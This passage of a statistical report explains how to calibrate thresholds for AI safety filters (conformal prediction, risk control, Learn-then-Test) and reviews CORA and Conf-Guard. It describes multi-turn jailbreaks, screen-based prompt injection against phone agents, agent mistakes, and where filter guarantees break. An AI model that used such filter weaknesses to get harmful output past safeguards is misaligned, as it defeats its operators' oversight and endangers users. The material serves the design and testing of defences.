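Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, reach the same numbers starting from Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits one kind of error and minimizes the other. They enforce the limit by ranking held-out scores and choosing the rank from the same binomial sum, and they give 59 as the smallest sample for a 5% error rate at 95% confidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, apply the method with default settings of a 10% error rate and 90% confidence, which require at least 22 cases.

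Simpler formulas require more data than the exact sum. The explicit formula of the scenario approach, in the one-variable version that O'Sullivan and colleagues give, requires 600 requests where 299 are enough. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives another formula, which subtracts √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) from the target error rate. At β = 0.05 that correction stays above 1% until n reaches about 15,000, so a smaller sample can't certify a 1% miss rate this way. A computer can evaluate the exact sum instantly, so there is little reason to use the simpler formulas.

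### The same rule from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and others developed in the late 1990s, arrives at this threshold by ranking. In its most common form, *split conformal prediction*, the scoring model comes from one part of the data and the threshold from another. For a new request with score s, the operator computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s) / (n + 1)

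A small p means s would be unusually low for a harmful request. The filter lets the request through if p ≤ α, where α is the target miss rate, and refuses it otherwise.

The condition p ≤ α holds when at most r calibration scores lie at or below s, where r is α(n+1) rounded down to a whole number, minus 1. This happens exactly when s is less than the (r+1)-th smallest calibration score, so the filter refuses when s is at or above that score, as in the scenario program.

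The usual guarantee assumes that the new harmful request is exchangeable with the n sampled ones, so it is equally likely to take any of the n+1 ranks. The filter misses it only if it is among the r+1 lowest, so the probability of a miss is at most (r+1)/(n+1), which is at most α. This is the average bound (r+d)/(n+1) with d = 1.

O'Sullivan and colleagues prove the connection in both directions. With one variable, their procedure discards one score at a time, and every discarded score violates all later solutions. The scenario bounds therefore hold with equality and yield the conformal guarantees. For the other direction, they use each sampled constraint's value at the solution as a conformal score and recover the average bound d/(n+1) for fully supported problems. Calafiore derives the same Beta distribution from the one-variable program. Vovk traces the idea, which predates both fields,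 to statistical work by Wilks in 1941 and by Scheffé and Tukey in 1945.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) applies the ranking rule to a robot. A learned program steers the robot by changing the language instructions that its control model receives, and some of these changes make the robot perform worse. The threshold for permitting a change comes only from calibration examples in which steering made performance worse. When a change would make performance worse, the probability of permitting it is then at most α, on average over calibration samples.

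### Average and high-confidence guarantees

Conformal prediction with n = 1,000 and α = 1% gives α(n+1) = 10.01, so r = 9. The high-confidence guarantee allowed only r = 4. The table compares these choices with r = 10, which an operator gets by tuning the threshold until the filter misses 1% of the sample.

| r, with n = 1,000 | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
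|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.004% | 0.30% |
| 4 | 0.50% | 2.9% | 0.91% |
| 5 | 0.60% | 6.6% | 1.05% |
| 9 | 1.00% | 46% | 1.57% |
| 10 | 1.10% | 58% | 1.69% |

At r = 9 the average guarantee holds, but about 46% of calibration samples give a threshold whose true miss rate is above 1%. Most of these miss rates are only modestly above 1%, though 5% of all samples give one above 1.57%.

Tong and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation with 1,000 data sets. When they tuned a threshold on each data set until the measured error rate was at most 5%, the true error rate exceeded 5% about half the time. Cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over several splits of the data, did no better. When they set the threshold using the rank from the binomial sum, the true rate stayed within 5% for at least 95% of the data sets. On the real messages in Vovk's spam data, with 999 calibration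 messages and a 5% target, the error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% over eight random splits, although part of that spread comes from measuring each rate on only 1,000 test messages.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes the ordinary conformal guarantee as an average over the calibration set, the new input and its label. An operator who calibrates once and runs the filter for a year has only one calibration set, and a good average over all possible sets doesn't help if that one is bad. The high-confidence guarantee fits this case better. The average guarantee makes more sense for a filter that the operator recalibrates every day on fresh samples, because its long-run miss rate is an average over many calibration sets.

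Conformal prediction can also provide the high-confidence guarantee if α is lowered. Setting α to 0.5% instead of 1% gives r = 4, and the resulting threshold keeps the miss rate within 1% for 97% of samples. For a 1% miss rate, the high-confidence guarantee needs at least 299 harmful requests, while the average guarantee needs at least 99. With fewer than 99, r would have to be negative, so conformal prediction can certify only a rule that refuses everything.

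The high-confidence guarantee also weakens with repeated use. At β = 0.05, an operator who recalibrates monthly with independent samples could have a 46% chance of setting at least one bad threshold in a year. Lowering β to one in a million makes this very unlikely, but with r = 0 it raises the sample size required for a 1% miss rate from 299 to 1,375.

### Tied scores

Language models used as scorers often return tied scores, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the email test by Bista and colleagues. Ties make the Beta distribution inexact, but the error is conservative.

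To see why, give every request a random tie-breaker and sort by score first and tie-breaker second. No two requests are now equal, so the exact law holds for a filter that refuses everything at or above the (r+1)-th place in this order. The real filter ignores tie-breakers and refuses every request whose score is at least t, including tied requests that the first filter would have let through. It therefore misses no more, and

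P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(n,i) εⁱ (1−ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, r

This works only if the filter refuses requests that score exactly t. If the code refuses only requests that score above t, all requests tied at t get through and the bound fails.

Ties cause extra refusals. Suppose four harmful requests score below 0.2, another 300 score exactly 0.2, and r = 4. The threshold is 0.2, and the filter also refuses every harmless request with that score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that, under the average guarantee, the share of cases caught exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1) plus the probability that a new case ties with a calibration case. Randomizing the decision for tied requests removes this excess, though two users who send identical requests may then get different answers.

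### What breaks the bound

The derivation treats r as a constant. Suppose an operator fixes r = 4, sees that the sixth-smallest score is far above the fifth, and moves the threshold up to the sixth. The choice of r now depends on the scores, so the bound for r = 4 no longer applies. O'Sullivan and colleagues find this mistake in a 2024 paper by Lin and Bansal, who chose the number of samples to discard only after collecting them all.

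Lowering the threshold is safe because it never increases the miss rate. If the miss rate is at most 1% with the threshold at the fifth-smallest score, it is also at most 1% at every lower threshold. An operator who wants to be able to raise the threshold, or to quote a tighter limit for a smaller r, can choose from three corrections.

- Decide on a list of candidates in advance and split β among them. With r anywhere from 0 to 9 and β = 0.005 for each, the limit for r = 4 rises from 0.91% to 1.25%.
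- Use a limit that holds for every threshold at once. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, give a simple one, in which the miss rate is at most r/n + √(ln(2/β)/(2n)). For n = 1,000 the second term is 4.3 percentage points, which is hopeless for a 1% target. They prefer a band by Dümbgen and Wellner that is much narrower at the extremes, where small values of r lie.
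- Choose r on a separate set of cases and calibrate on fresh ones.

Tong and colleagues offer a graph that can lead users to make the first kind of mistake. It plots the limit on one error rate against the achievable range of the other, so that users can choose a trade-off. They applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings, which began in 60 of 6,365 observations. For users who accept false alarms in up to 40% of peaceful cases, they suggest a 20% limit on missed killings at 90% confidence. But the stated confidence applies to each limit separately, so a user who chooses a limit by looking at the graph has less confidence than stated.

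Choosing the scoring model on the calibration sample causes the same problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers, as an exercise, to explain why the guarantee is lost when they keep whichever of two models has the lower calibration error. As *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) explains, the selection uses the calibration cases but not the new case, so they are no longer exchangeable after it. If ten filters had independent calibration scores, the chance that at least one of ten 95% bounds fails would be 40%. Selection also favors filters whose bounds fail, because a sample whose harmful scores happen to be high gives a high threshold and few false refusals. Comparing false-refusal rates at the calibrated thresholds still uses the calibration scores, even if the harmless requests come from a separate set.

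The operator can split β across the candidate models here too. With ten models, each gets β = 0.005, which raises the number of harmful requests needed for a 1% miss rate with r = 0 from 299 to 528. The operator can also draw a fresh calibration sample for the selected model. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* uses a single sample for both selection and calibration. It treats selection as part of model fitting and includes the new case in the selection, as the symmetry argument requires.

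Near-duplicate prompts weaken the guarantee, and no choice of r fixes this. Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts are really 100 attack templates with ten variants each, all variants of a template get the same score, and new attacks use new templates. With r = 4, the fifth-smallest score belongs to the lowest-scoring template, so the threshold is the minimum of 100 independent scores. The chance that the miss rate exceeds 1% is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, instead of the 2.9% it would be if the prompts were independent. The operator should count templates rather than prompts, and 100 templates are too few for this guarantee.

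Wrong labels can also make the filter too cautious. If ten of the 1,000 "harmful" requests are actually harmless and have the ten lowest scores, then at r = 4 one of them sets the threshold. The filter will miss very few harmful requests but refuse many harmless ones. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by choosing a different rank. The corrected rank depends on the data, and the chance of exceeding the target is then at most β plus terms that vanish only as the samples grow.

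### Several thresholds at once

A service may run separate filters for weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and so on, and refuse a request if any filter flags it. A harmless request then has several chances of being refused. To limit false refusals, the operator reverses the rule by calibrating on harmless requests and setting each threshold as low as possible while letting through all but r of them. With r = 0, each threshold is just above that filter's highest score on the harmless requests, and V is now the false-refusal rate.

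Calafiore's risk-budget rule combines the separate guarantees. If filter k has a false-refusal rate of at most εₖ with confidence 1−βₖ, then the rate at which at least one filter refuses a harmless request is at most the sum of the εₖ, with confidence at least 1 minus the sum of the βₖ. The rule holds because the chance that at least one guarantee fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. If they all hold, the chance that at least one filter refuses a harmless request is at most the sum of the separate false-refusal rates. A request that three filters refuse counts three times in that sum, so overlap between filters can only make the true rate lower than the sum. The filters needn't be independent, and they can share one sample.

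Suppose the operator wants total false refusals below 1% across ten filters, with 95% confidence. An equal split gives each filter ε = 0.1% and β = 0.005. With r = 0, the operator needs at least ln(0.005)/ln(0.999) = 5,295.7 samples, which rounds up to 5,296 harmless requests, each scored by all ten filters. If the filters' scores were known to be independent, Calafiore's sharper version of the rule would reduce this number by only 47.

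The sum can be well above the actual failure rate. In Calafiore's simulation of a predictor with four thresholds, the total budget was 22%, but the actual failure rate averaged about 6% and exceeded 13% in only about 1% of calibration samples.

For the ten filters, the violation theorem does much better. Setting ten thresholds is a convex scenario program with d = 10, and with r = 0 its solution is the same set of thresholds. The theorem then guarantees the 1% total from 1,568 requests. Forcing all ten filters to share a single threshold reduces the problem to one variable again:

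| Method, for a 1% total at 95% confidence | Harmless requests needed | Limit for each filter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk budget, equal shares | 5,296 | 0.1% |
| Violation theorem, ten thresholds | 1,568 | none below 1% |
| One shared threshold | 299 | none below 1% |

A shared threshold makes sense only if a score of 0.6 means about the same thing in every category. Calafiore tried the equivalent for the four-step predictor and got slightly tighter margins, but could no longer set the margins separately.

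That ability is the main reason to use the risk budget. An operator who worries most about weapons could set the risk at 0.55% for the weapons filter and 0.05% for each of the other nine, keeping β = 0.005 for every filter. This takes 10,594 harmless requests. The other nine filters must refuse none of them, while the weapons filter may refuse more than 30, so its threshold can be lower.

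## Which harm the bound controls

The thresholds derived so far limit an error rate within one class, either the share of harmful requests that are missed or the share of harmless requests that are refused. Some published guarantees for AI filters limit a different rate but are worded almost identically. When harm is rare, such a guarantee can be useless even if it is valid.

### Three rates of missed harm

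- The *miss rate* is the share of harmful requests that the filter lets through.
- The *overall harm rate* is the share of all requests that are harmful and let through.
- The *impurity* is the share of let-through requests that are harmful.

All three rates count the same failures but divide them by different totals. The service in the earlier example receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Its filter lets through 989,060 requests, including 50 harmful ones. The table compares this filter with one that never refuses anything.

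| Rate | Filter that misses 50 | Filter that never refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 50/1,000 = 5% | 1,000/1,000 = 100% |
| Overall harm rate | 50/1,000,000 = 0.005% | 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Impurity | 50/989,060 = 0.0051% | 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.1% |

If the operator promises an overall harm rate below 1%, the filter that never refuses meets that limit by a factor of ten, because only 0.1% of requests are harmful. It would also meet a 1% limit on impurity.

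Two equations connect the rates:

overall harm rate = (share of requests that are harmful) × (miss rate)

impurity = (overall harm rate) / (share of requests let through)

So an operator who wants a 5% miss rate on this traffic but can only limit the overall harm rate has to set that limit at 0.005%. The second equation shows that impurity is never lower than the overall harm rate. The two are nearly equal for a filter that refuses few requests, but a filter that refuses half of all requests has an impurity twice its overall harm rate.

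The miss rate measures how well the filter detects harm. The overall harm rate multiplied by the traffic gives the number of harmful requests that get through, which an operator needs to estimate total damage. Impurity matters to someone who has to rely on what the filter passes. But the overall harm rate and impurity both depend on how much harm people attempt. If attackers sent ten times as many harmful requests of the same kinds, both would rise roughly tenfold while the miss rate stayed at 5%.

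### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction limits the probability of an error. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends this limit to the average of a loss, which can be any number up to some maximum B. The loss must be monotone, which for a refusal filter means that raising the threshold never reduces the loss.

Let Lᵢ(t) be the loss on calibration case i at threshold t. The operator can aim the rule at either of two rates:

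- For the miss rate, the cases are harmful requests, and the loss is 1 if the filter lets the request through and 0 if it doesn't.
- For the overall harm rate, the cases are requests of every kind, and the loss is 1 only if the request is harmful and the filter lets it through.

The operator then chooses the highest t that satisfies

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and refuses everything if no t does. If the new case is exchangeable with the sampled ones, its average loss is at most α. This is an average guarantee.

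The proof uses the same symmetry as the average bound of the scenario approach.

1. Imagine that the operator could also see the new case. Let t′ be the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n+1 cases is at most α.
2. The actual rule doesn't see the new case and assumes that its loss is B, the worst possible. This makes it at least as cautious, so t ≤ t′. Since the loss never falls as the threshold rises, the new case's loss at t is no greater than its loss at t′.
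3. The value of t′ doesn't depend on the order of the n+1 cases, and the new case is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at t′ is therefore the average of the n+1 losses, which is at most α.

The rule also has a minimum sample size. Even if every sampled loss is zero, the left-hand side still equals B/(n+1). With B = 1 and α = 1%, n+1 must be at least 100, so the operator needs at least 99 cases. (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* asks for more than 99, because its version of the theorem includes losses that approach zero without reaching it.)

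A 1% guarantee on the miss rate requires a sample of 99 harmful requests. For the overall harm rate, the 99 requests can be of any kind. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 99 contains no harmful requests about 91% of the time. The loss is then zero at every threshold, so the rule selects the highest one available and the filter refuses nothing, although the 1% guarantee still holds.

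An operator could get a useful filter by bounding the overall harm rate at α = 0.005%, which corresponds to a 5% miss rate on this traffic. That takes at least 19,999 random requests, of which about 20 will be harmful. Calibrating on harmful requests alone takes at least 19. Both need about the same number of harmful requests, but the first also requires labeling nearly 20,000 harmless ones.

When every loss is either 0 or 1, conformal risk control chooses the same threshold as conformal prediction. It becomes useful when some failures are worse than others. For example, an operator could count a missed weapons request as 1 and a missed spam request as 0.01. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, defining the loss as the share of a polyp's pixels that the software failed to mark. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000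 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

They also show that, for i.i.d. cases with continuous scores, the average loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1) where the limit binds, so with a large sample another valid rule can be only slightly less cautious. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) still gives a construction that improves any valid rule under the same exchangeability assumption.

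### Why impurity can rise as the threshold tightens

Lowering the threshold never lets more harmful requests through. But it also stops harmless requests, and impurity depends on both numbers.

Two of Jev's scores show the effect. The harmless question about suicide scores 0.59, and the harmful one about sniping a politician scores 0.47. Suppose these are the only two requests. At t = 0.6 the filter lets both through, so impurity is 50%. At t = 0.5 it refuses the harmless question but lets the harmful one through, so impurity is 100%. At t = 0.4 it refuses both, so no harmful request gets through.

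A better scoring model makes this rarer. If the scores were accurate probabilities, impurity over all traffic would fall steadily as the threshold dropped, because the newly refused requests would always be riskier than those still allowed. But the proof of conformal risk control requires a loss that is monotone for every individual case, and no scoring model can make impurity meet that requirement.

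Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, met this problem with a language model that answers a question only when it is confident enough. They wanted to limit the share of wrong answers among those it gives, which is the impurity of its answers. They turned that share into a loss for each question:

- a wrong answer costs 1 − α,
- a right answer costs −α, and
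- declining to answer costs 0.

The share of wrong answers is at most α exactly when the average loss is at most 0. A stricter threshold lowers the loss when it removes a wrong answer and raises it when it removes a right one. Step 2 of the proof then fails, because a stricter threshold no longer guarantees a smaller loss.

This failure can be severe. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct non-monotone losses for which their rule's average loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever the target. They also offer a repair that replaces the loss at each threshold t with the largest loss at t or any stricter threshold. This repair is useless for Lin and Dong's loss because declining is always one of the stricter options and has a loss of 0, so a right answer no longer earns credit. No threshold can then satisfy the rule, and the system declines every question.

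Lin and Dong instead apply the repair to the average cost over the whole sample. This keeps the credit for right answers, but the guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit. With a 15% target, the share of wrong answers averaged 14.3% on one benchmark and 13.8% on another, and the system answered 46.2% and 58.7% of the questions, respectively. These are good results, but an operator with a few hundred cases can't tell from the theory how far to trust them.

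*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by splitting the proof into two steps. The first shows that monotone losses make the rule stable, meaning that a threshold chosen without the new case is no worse than one chosen with it. The second shows that stability is enough to limit the average loss. The bound could therefore also hold for a non-monotone loss whose rule is stable for some other reason.

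### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn-then-Test*, the method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, propose, doesn't need a monotone loss at all. It treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. The cases must be i.i.d., and the result is a high-confidence guarantee. In its most useful form, the operator

1. lists candidate thresholds in a fixed order before looking at the calibration sample, usually starting with those most likely to be safe,
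2. computes a p-value for each candidate, which limits the chance of seeing such a good result if the candidate's true rate were above α,
3. goes down the list, certifies each candidate whose p-value is at most β, and stops at the first one that fails, and
4. uses any certified threshold.

For impurity, the p-value can come from the binomial sum used earlier. If m sampled requests pass at a threshold and k of them are harmful, the p-value is the probability of at most k harmful requests in m independent draws when each is harmful with probability α. (For fractional losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a general inequality instead.)

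Suppose an operator has 2,000 labelled requests and wants impurity of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The operator decides to test four thresholds from the strictest to the loosest:

| Threshold | Let through | Harmful among them | Impurity in the sample | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 600 | 1 | 0.17% | 0.017 |
| 0.3 | 900 | 3 | 0.33% | 0.021 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 6 | 0.60% | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 6 | 0.40% | 0.007 |

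The test certifies thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, then fails at 0.4 and stops, so the operator can use 0.3. There is strong evidence for a threshold of 0.5, because it lets through 500 more requests without any more harmful ones, but the procedure never tests it.

Testing several thresholds doesn't require a smaller β for each, and *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains why. The procedure tests candidates in order and stops at the first one it can't certify, so it can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first candidate on the list whose true rate is above α. The true rates and the order determine which candidate this is, and the sample doesn't affect it. The first mistake can therefore come only from that one test, with probability at most β. This argument would fail if the operator rearranged the list after seeing the table, to try 0.5 first.

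The alternative is a *Bonferroni correction*, which splits β equally among the candidates and allows them in any order. With four candidates, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0125. That would certify only 0.5, so in this example the correction gives the better threshold. With many candidates, it usually does worse. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters the claims that an AI model makes about an image, to limit the share of false claims among those it keeps. It corrects for up to 20,000 candidate thresholds with 400 calibration examples. At 90% confidence, this raises the limit it can guarantee from 10% to 17%.

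A fixed order works best if it runs from the lowest likely risk to the highest. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) starts with very short lists of recommendations, which should contain few bad items, and lengthens them until a test fails. For impurity, starting with the strictest threshold is a mistake. With α = 1% and β = 0.05, a threshold must let through at least 299 sampled requests to pass, even if none of them is harmful. A filter that refuses nearly everything would let through too few and fail, which would end the testing at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points that share β, which helps if nobody knows in advance where the safe thresholds lie.

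*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods on AI summaries of medical records. Conformal risk control limits the chance that a summary contains an unsupported sentence that the system hasn't flagged. Learn-then-Test limits the share of important omissions that the system fails to show a clinician. The system shows a source sentence only if its scores for importance and for being absent from the summary each meet a threshold. Bedi and colleagues test 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that show the most text. With a 15% target for both risks, unflagged unsupported sentences appeared in an average of 5.7% to 12.8% of summaries, depending on which of five datasets was used, and the system failed to show an average of 2.0% to 10.4% of important omissions. Bedi and colleagues attribute the wider margin below the target for omissions to the high-confidence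 guarantee.

They also warn against calibrating one threshold and then adding a second condition, because the second condition can hide omissions that the calibrated threshold would have shown. The same can happen to a refusal filter. The second stage of Anthropic's auto mode increased misses, so a guarantee calibrated on the first stage alone would no longer have applied.

### CORA: whether a phone agent may act

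A phone agent is an AI model that operates a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter between such an agent and the phone. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 1, based on the screen, the user's goal and the recent history. If the score is at or below the threshold, the phone executes the action. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reconsider.

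CORA's loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the phone executes it, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is the highest t for which

(number of harmful sampled actions executed at t + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This is conformal risk control with B = 1, and the sampled cases are proposed actions of every kind. It therefore bounds the overall harm rate. (The short proof that Feng and colleagues give skips the comparison with t′, but CORA's loss is monotone, so the standard proof applies.)

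They write, however, that α = 0.01 ensures that "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful" on average. Autonomous actions are the ones the phone executes, so this would be a limit on impurity, which the rule doesn't provide. If the Guardian let through half of all proposed actions, and 1% of all proposed actions were both harmful and executed, then 2% of executed actions would be harmful. Neither figure measures the share of harmful actions the Guardian stops.

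With α = 5%, the rule selected a threshold of 0.952. In a test on 1,075 held-out actions, the published percentages convert to 967 actions executed by the phone, 26 of them harmful. The overall harm rate was 2.42% and impurity was 2.7%. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have executed 922 actions, six of them harmful, so the calibrated threshold allowed 45 more actions, 20 of them harmful. Feng and colleagues count this as a success because the phone executed more actions within the budget. But a user would hardly want that exchange, which results from the rule always selecting the loosest threshold within the budget.

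The guarantee also covers only the Guardian's decision. In a comparison of different Diagnosticians at the same threshold, the phone executed 93.30% of actions. The overall harm rate was 5.67%, above the 5% budget, probably because the Diagnostician released some actions that the Guardian had stopped.

For a harder test, Feng and colleagues built *Phone-Harm*, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 benign phone tasks written by people. The harmful tasks use 29 common apps and fall into three groups of 50:

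- misuse, where the user asks for something harmful, such as giving a stranger access to a document of passwords,
- injection, where text on the screen tries to redirect the agent, and
- misbehavior, where the agent makes a dangerous mistake on an innocent task, such as buying something with one tap.

Each step has its own harm label. An AI judge assigns the labels during testing, and Feng and colleagues checked the judge against human annotators. They kept the benchmark separate from the data used for training and calibration, so it tests the filter under new conditions, where the formal guarantee doesn't apply.

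| System, on all 300 tasks | Steps executed | Overall harm rate | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no filter | 68.75% | 0.20% | 0.29% |
| AutoGLM, no filter | 72.22% | 1.79% | 2.48% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, no filter | 77.28% | 2.87% | 3.71% |
| CORA | 89.69% | 2.19% | 2.44% |

The choice of rate changes the ranking. Unfiltered AutoGLM has a lower overall harm rate than CORA, but CORA has a very slightly lower impurity because CORA executes many more steps. Feng and colleagues call the share of steps executed "goal achievement", although it doesn't measure whether the agent finishes its task. In a separate test of 20 safe tasks, the agent completed eight with CORA and six without it, a difference too small to mean much.

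CORA's overall harm rate also depends on the mix of tasks. On the 150 harmful tasks alone it was 4.37%. Adding the benign tasks cut it to 2.19%, although the filter was the same and the phone executed just as many harmful steps. (The published figures for the harmful tasks alone aren't fully consistent. For GPT-5 mini they give an impurity of 0.34% and an overall harm rate of 0.40%, which the paper's own definitions make impossible.)

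A "5% risk budget" does not mean that CORA will stop 95% of harmful actions. On MobileRisk, another benchmark for phone agents, CORA detected 76.47% of the unsafe cases and missed 23.5%, while also flagging 53.92% of the safe ones. It still detected more unsafe cases than any of the systems it was compared with.

### Conf-Guard: when to stop a conversation

A chatbot filter that reads one message at a time can miss an attacker who spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) instead scores the conversation after every turn. It stops the conversation at the first turn whose risk score is at or above a threshold t, and withholds that turn's reply. In the paper, low scores mean danger, so the scores are reversed here to match this report's convention. A second version scores the user's prompt before the model replies.

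The calibration sample consists only of malicious conversations, each with a label for the first turn that produced a harmful reply. Conf-Guard fails on a conversation if the user sees such a reply. Zhang and colleagues derive the threshold from conformal risk control, but it reduces to the rule for single requests:

1. For each conversation, take the highest risk score at any turn up to and including the first harmful reply.
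2. The filter halts that conversation in time exactly when this number is at or above t.
3. Sort these numbers and set t to the (r+1)-th smallest, with r chosen as in conformal prediction.

On average over calibration samples, at most a share α of new malicious conversations will then show the user a harmful reply. This limits the miss rate per conversation instead of per request. Zhang and colleagues point out that this limit is much stronger than the same limit over all conversations, most of which might be benign.

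The guarantee covers the chatbot and the filter together, though. If the chatbot refuses every harmful request in a conversation, the conversation counts as a success even though Conf-Guard halted nothing. In one of the datasets described below, the chatbot resisted about half of the attacks unaided, so a target of stopping 40% could have been met without the filter.

#### Why the sample consists of whole conversations

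Conversations can be exchangeable even though the turns within them aren't. An attacker begins with harmless questions and adapts each message to the last reply, so the order of the turns matters. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a developer who picks attackers at random from a fixed pool and asks each to break the model by any means. The proof still holds when each attacker adapts freely during the conversation.

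This also means that a conversation counts as one sample, however long it is. One hundred conversations of six turns each provide 100 samples, not 600. Counting each turn as a sample is the same error as counting rewordings of one attack template as separate prompts.

#### Results on six datasets

Zhang and colleagues found no dataset with labels for every turn, so they made three pairs of datasets. In the "Gemini" and "GPT" pairs, one AI model attacks another, using 13 known strategies on ten topics. The Gemini pair uses Gemini 2.5 models on both sides, and the GPT pair uses GPT-4.1 to attack GPT-5. The third pair combines attacks written by human testers with benign conversations from WildChat. In each pair, the model responds normally in one dataset and has instructions to comply in the other. Three people checked a tenth of the malicious conversations in the three compliant datasets and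 agreed with the automatic labels 95.5% of the time.

The table shows attack success when each filter halts 5% of benign conversations. Attack success is the share of malicious conversations in which the user sees a harmful reply.

| Attacks | Responding model | Conf-Guard | Best other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Normal | 19.8% | 31.4% |
| Human testers | Compliant | 47.2% | 56.2% |
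| Gemini | Normal | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemini | Compliant | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT | Normal | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT | Compliant | 3.4% | 3.8% |

Conf-Guard's advantage comes from its scores. Each score combines an existing classifier with a measure of how far a turn lies from ordinary benign turns, using the combination that performs best on validation data. The conformal rule adds the guarantee but can't make a weak score more accurate.

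Attack success rates differ much more between human and machine attacks than between filters. With human testers and a compliant model, 47.2% of attacks succeeded. That figure comes from only 89 malicious test conversations, so it is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but it is still far above the 3.4% for GPT's attacks. The thresholds in this table come from the 5% limit on false refusals, not from a safety target chosen in advance. For the 47.2% result, the matching target was to stop 44.5% of attacks in time. An operator who wanted to stop 95% would have had to accept many more false refusals.

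Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant violation of the guarantee in any of the 78 combinations of dataset, setting and classifier. They then deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating on ten of the attack strategies and testing on the other three. The guarantee held for most of the classifiers but failed for some, including LlamaPromptGuard-2, a small classifier that takes only prompts as input. This was a fairly easy test, because the same Gemini model wrote the attacks on both sides of the split, and all three unseen strategies lead the chatbot towards harm gradually, as some of the calibration strategies do.

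#### Very small calibration samples

Malicious conversations are hard to collect, and Zhang and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds with any number of them. They demonstrate this with samples as small as 15 in the main experiment. The guarantee does hold at that size, but only modest targets are practical. The rule needs 1/(n+1) ≤ α, so with n = 15 the smallest possible α is 1/16, and the highest target Conf-Guard can meet without halting every conversation is 15/16, or 93.75%. If the operator asks for 95%, no threshold qualifies, and Conf-Guard halts every conversation before the first reply, including the benign ones.

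With 15 conversations, a 90% target can be met only on average. The threshold is then the smallest of the 15 numbers, and the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 18%. Each of the four machine-written datasets has 416 calibration conversations, which raises the highest possible target to 416/417, or about 99.8%.

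## Over-refusal against missed harm

A threshold calibrated on harmful requests limits the miss rate, whichever scoring model is used. It does not limit false refusals, which depend on how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Calibrating on harmless requests limits false refusals but not misses. An operator who cares about both errors needs to know how much one rises when the threshold is moved to reduce the other.

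### The trade-off as a curve

*Neyman-Pearson classification*, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, limits the error that matters more and makes the other as small as possible:

minimize P(S ≥ t, given that the request is harmless) subject to P(S < t, given that the request is harmful) ≤ ε

An operator can also fix the over-refusal rate and let the rate of missed harm vary. For example, the comparison of Conf-Guard with other classifiers held the share of halted benign conversations at 5% and let attack success vary.

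Most classifiers instead learn to minimize the total error rate. Tong and colleagues point out that this weights each class's error rate by how common the class is. That is a poor goal when harm is rare. In the million-request example, the filter makes 10,040 mistakes (50 misses and 9,990 false refusals), while a filter that never refuses makes only 1,000.

Suppose we knew how common every type of request is in harmful traffic and in harmless traffic. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, we could then catch 99% of harmful traffic while refusing as little harmless traffic as possible if we refused request types in order of their ratio of harmful share to harmless share, starting with the highest, until we reached 99%. Nobody can measure these ratios reliably for free text, so a real filter relies on a scoring model's ranking. Tong and colleagues therefore guarantee a limit on missed harm, but not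 that over-refusal will be as low as possible.

This example uses the distributions from one of their simulations. Scores average 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, and both sets are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The last column shows a better model, whose averages are 4 apart.

| Miss rate | False refusals, averages 2 apart | False refusals, averages 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
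| 1% | 63% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.9% |
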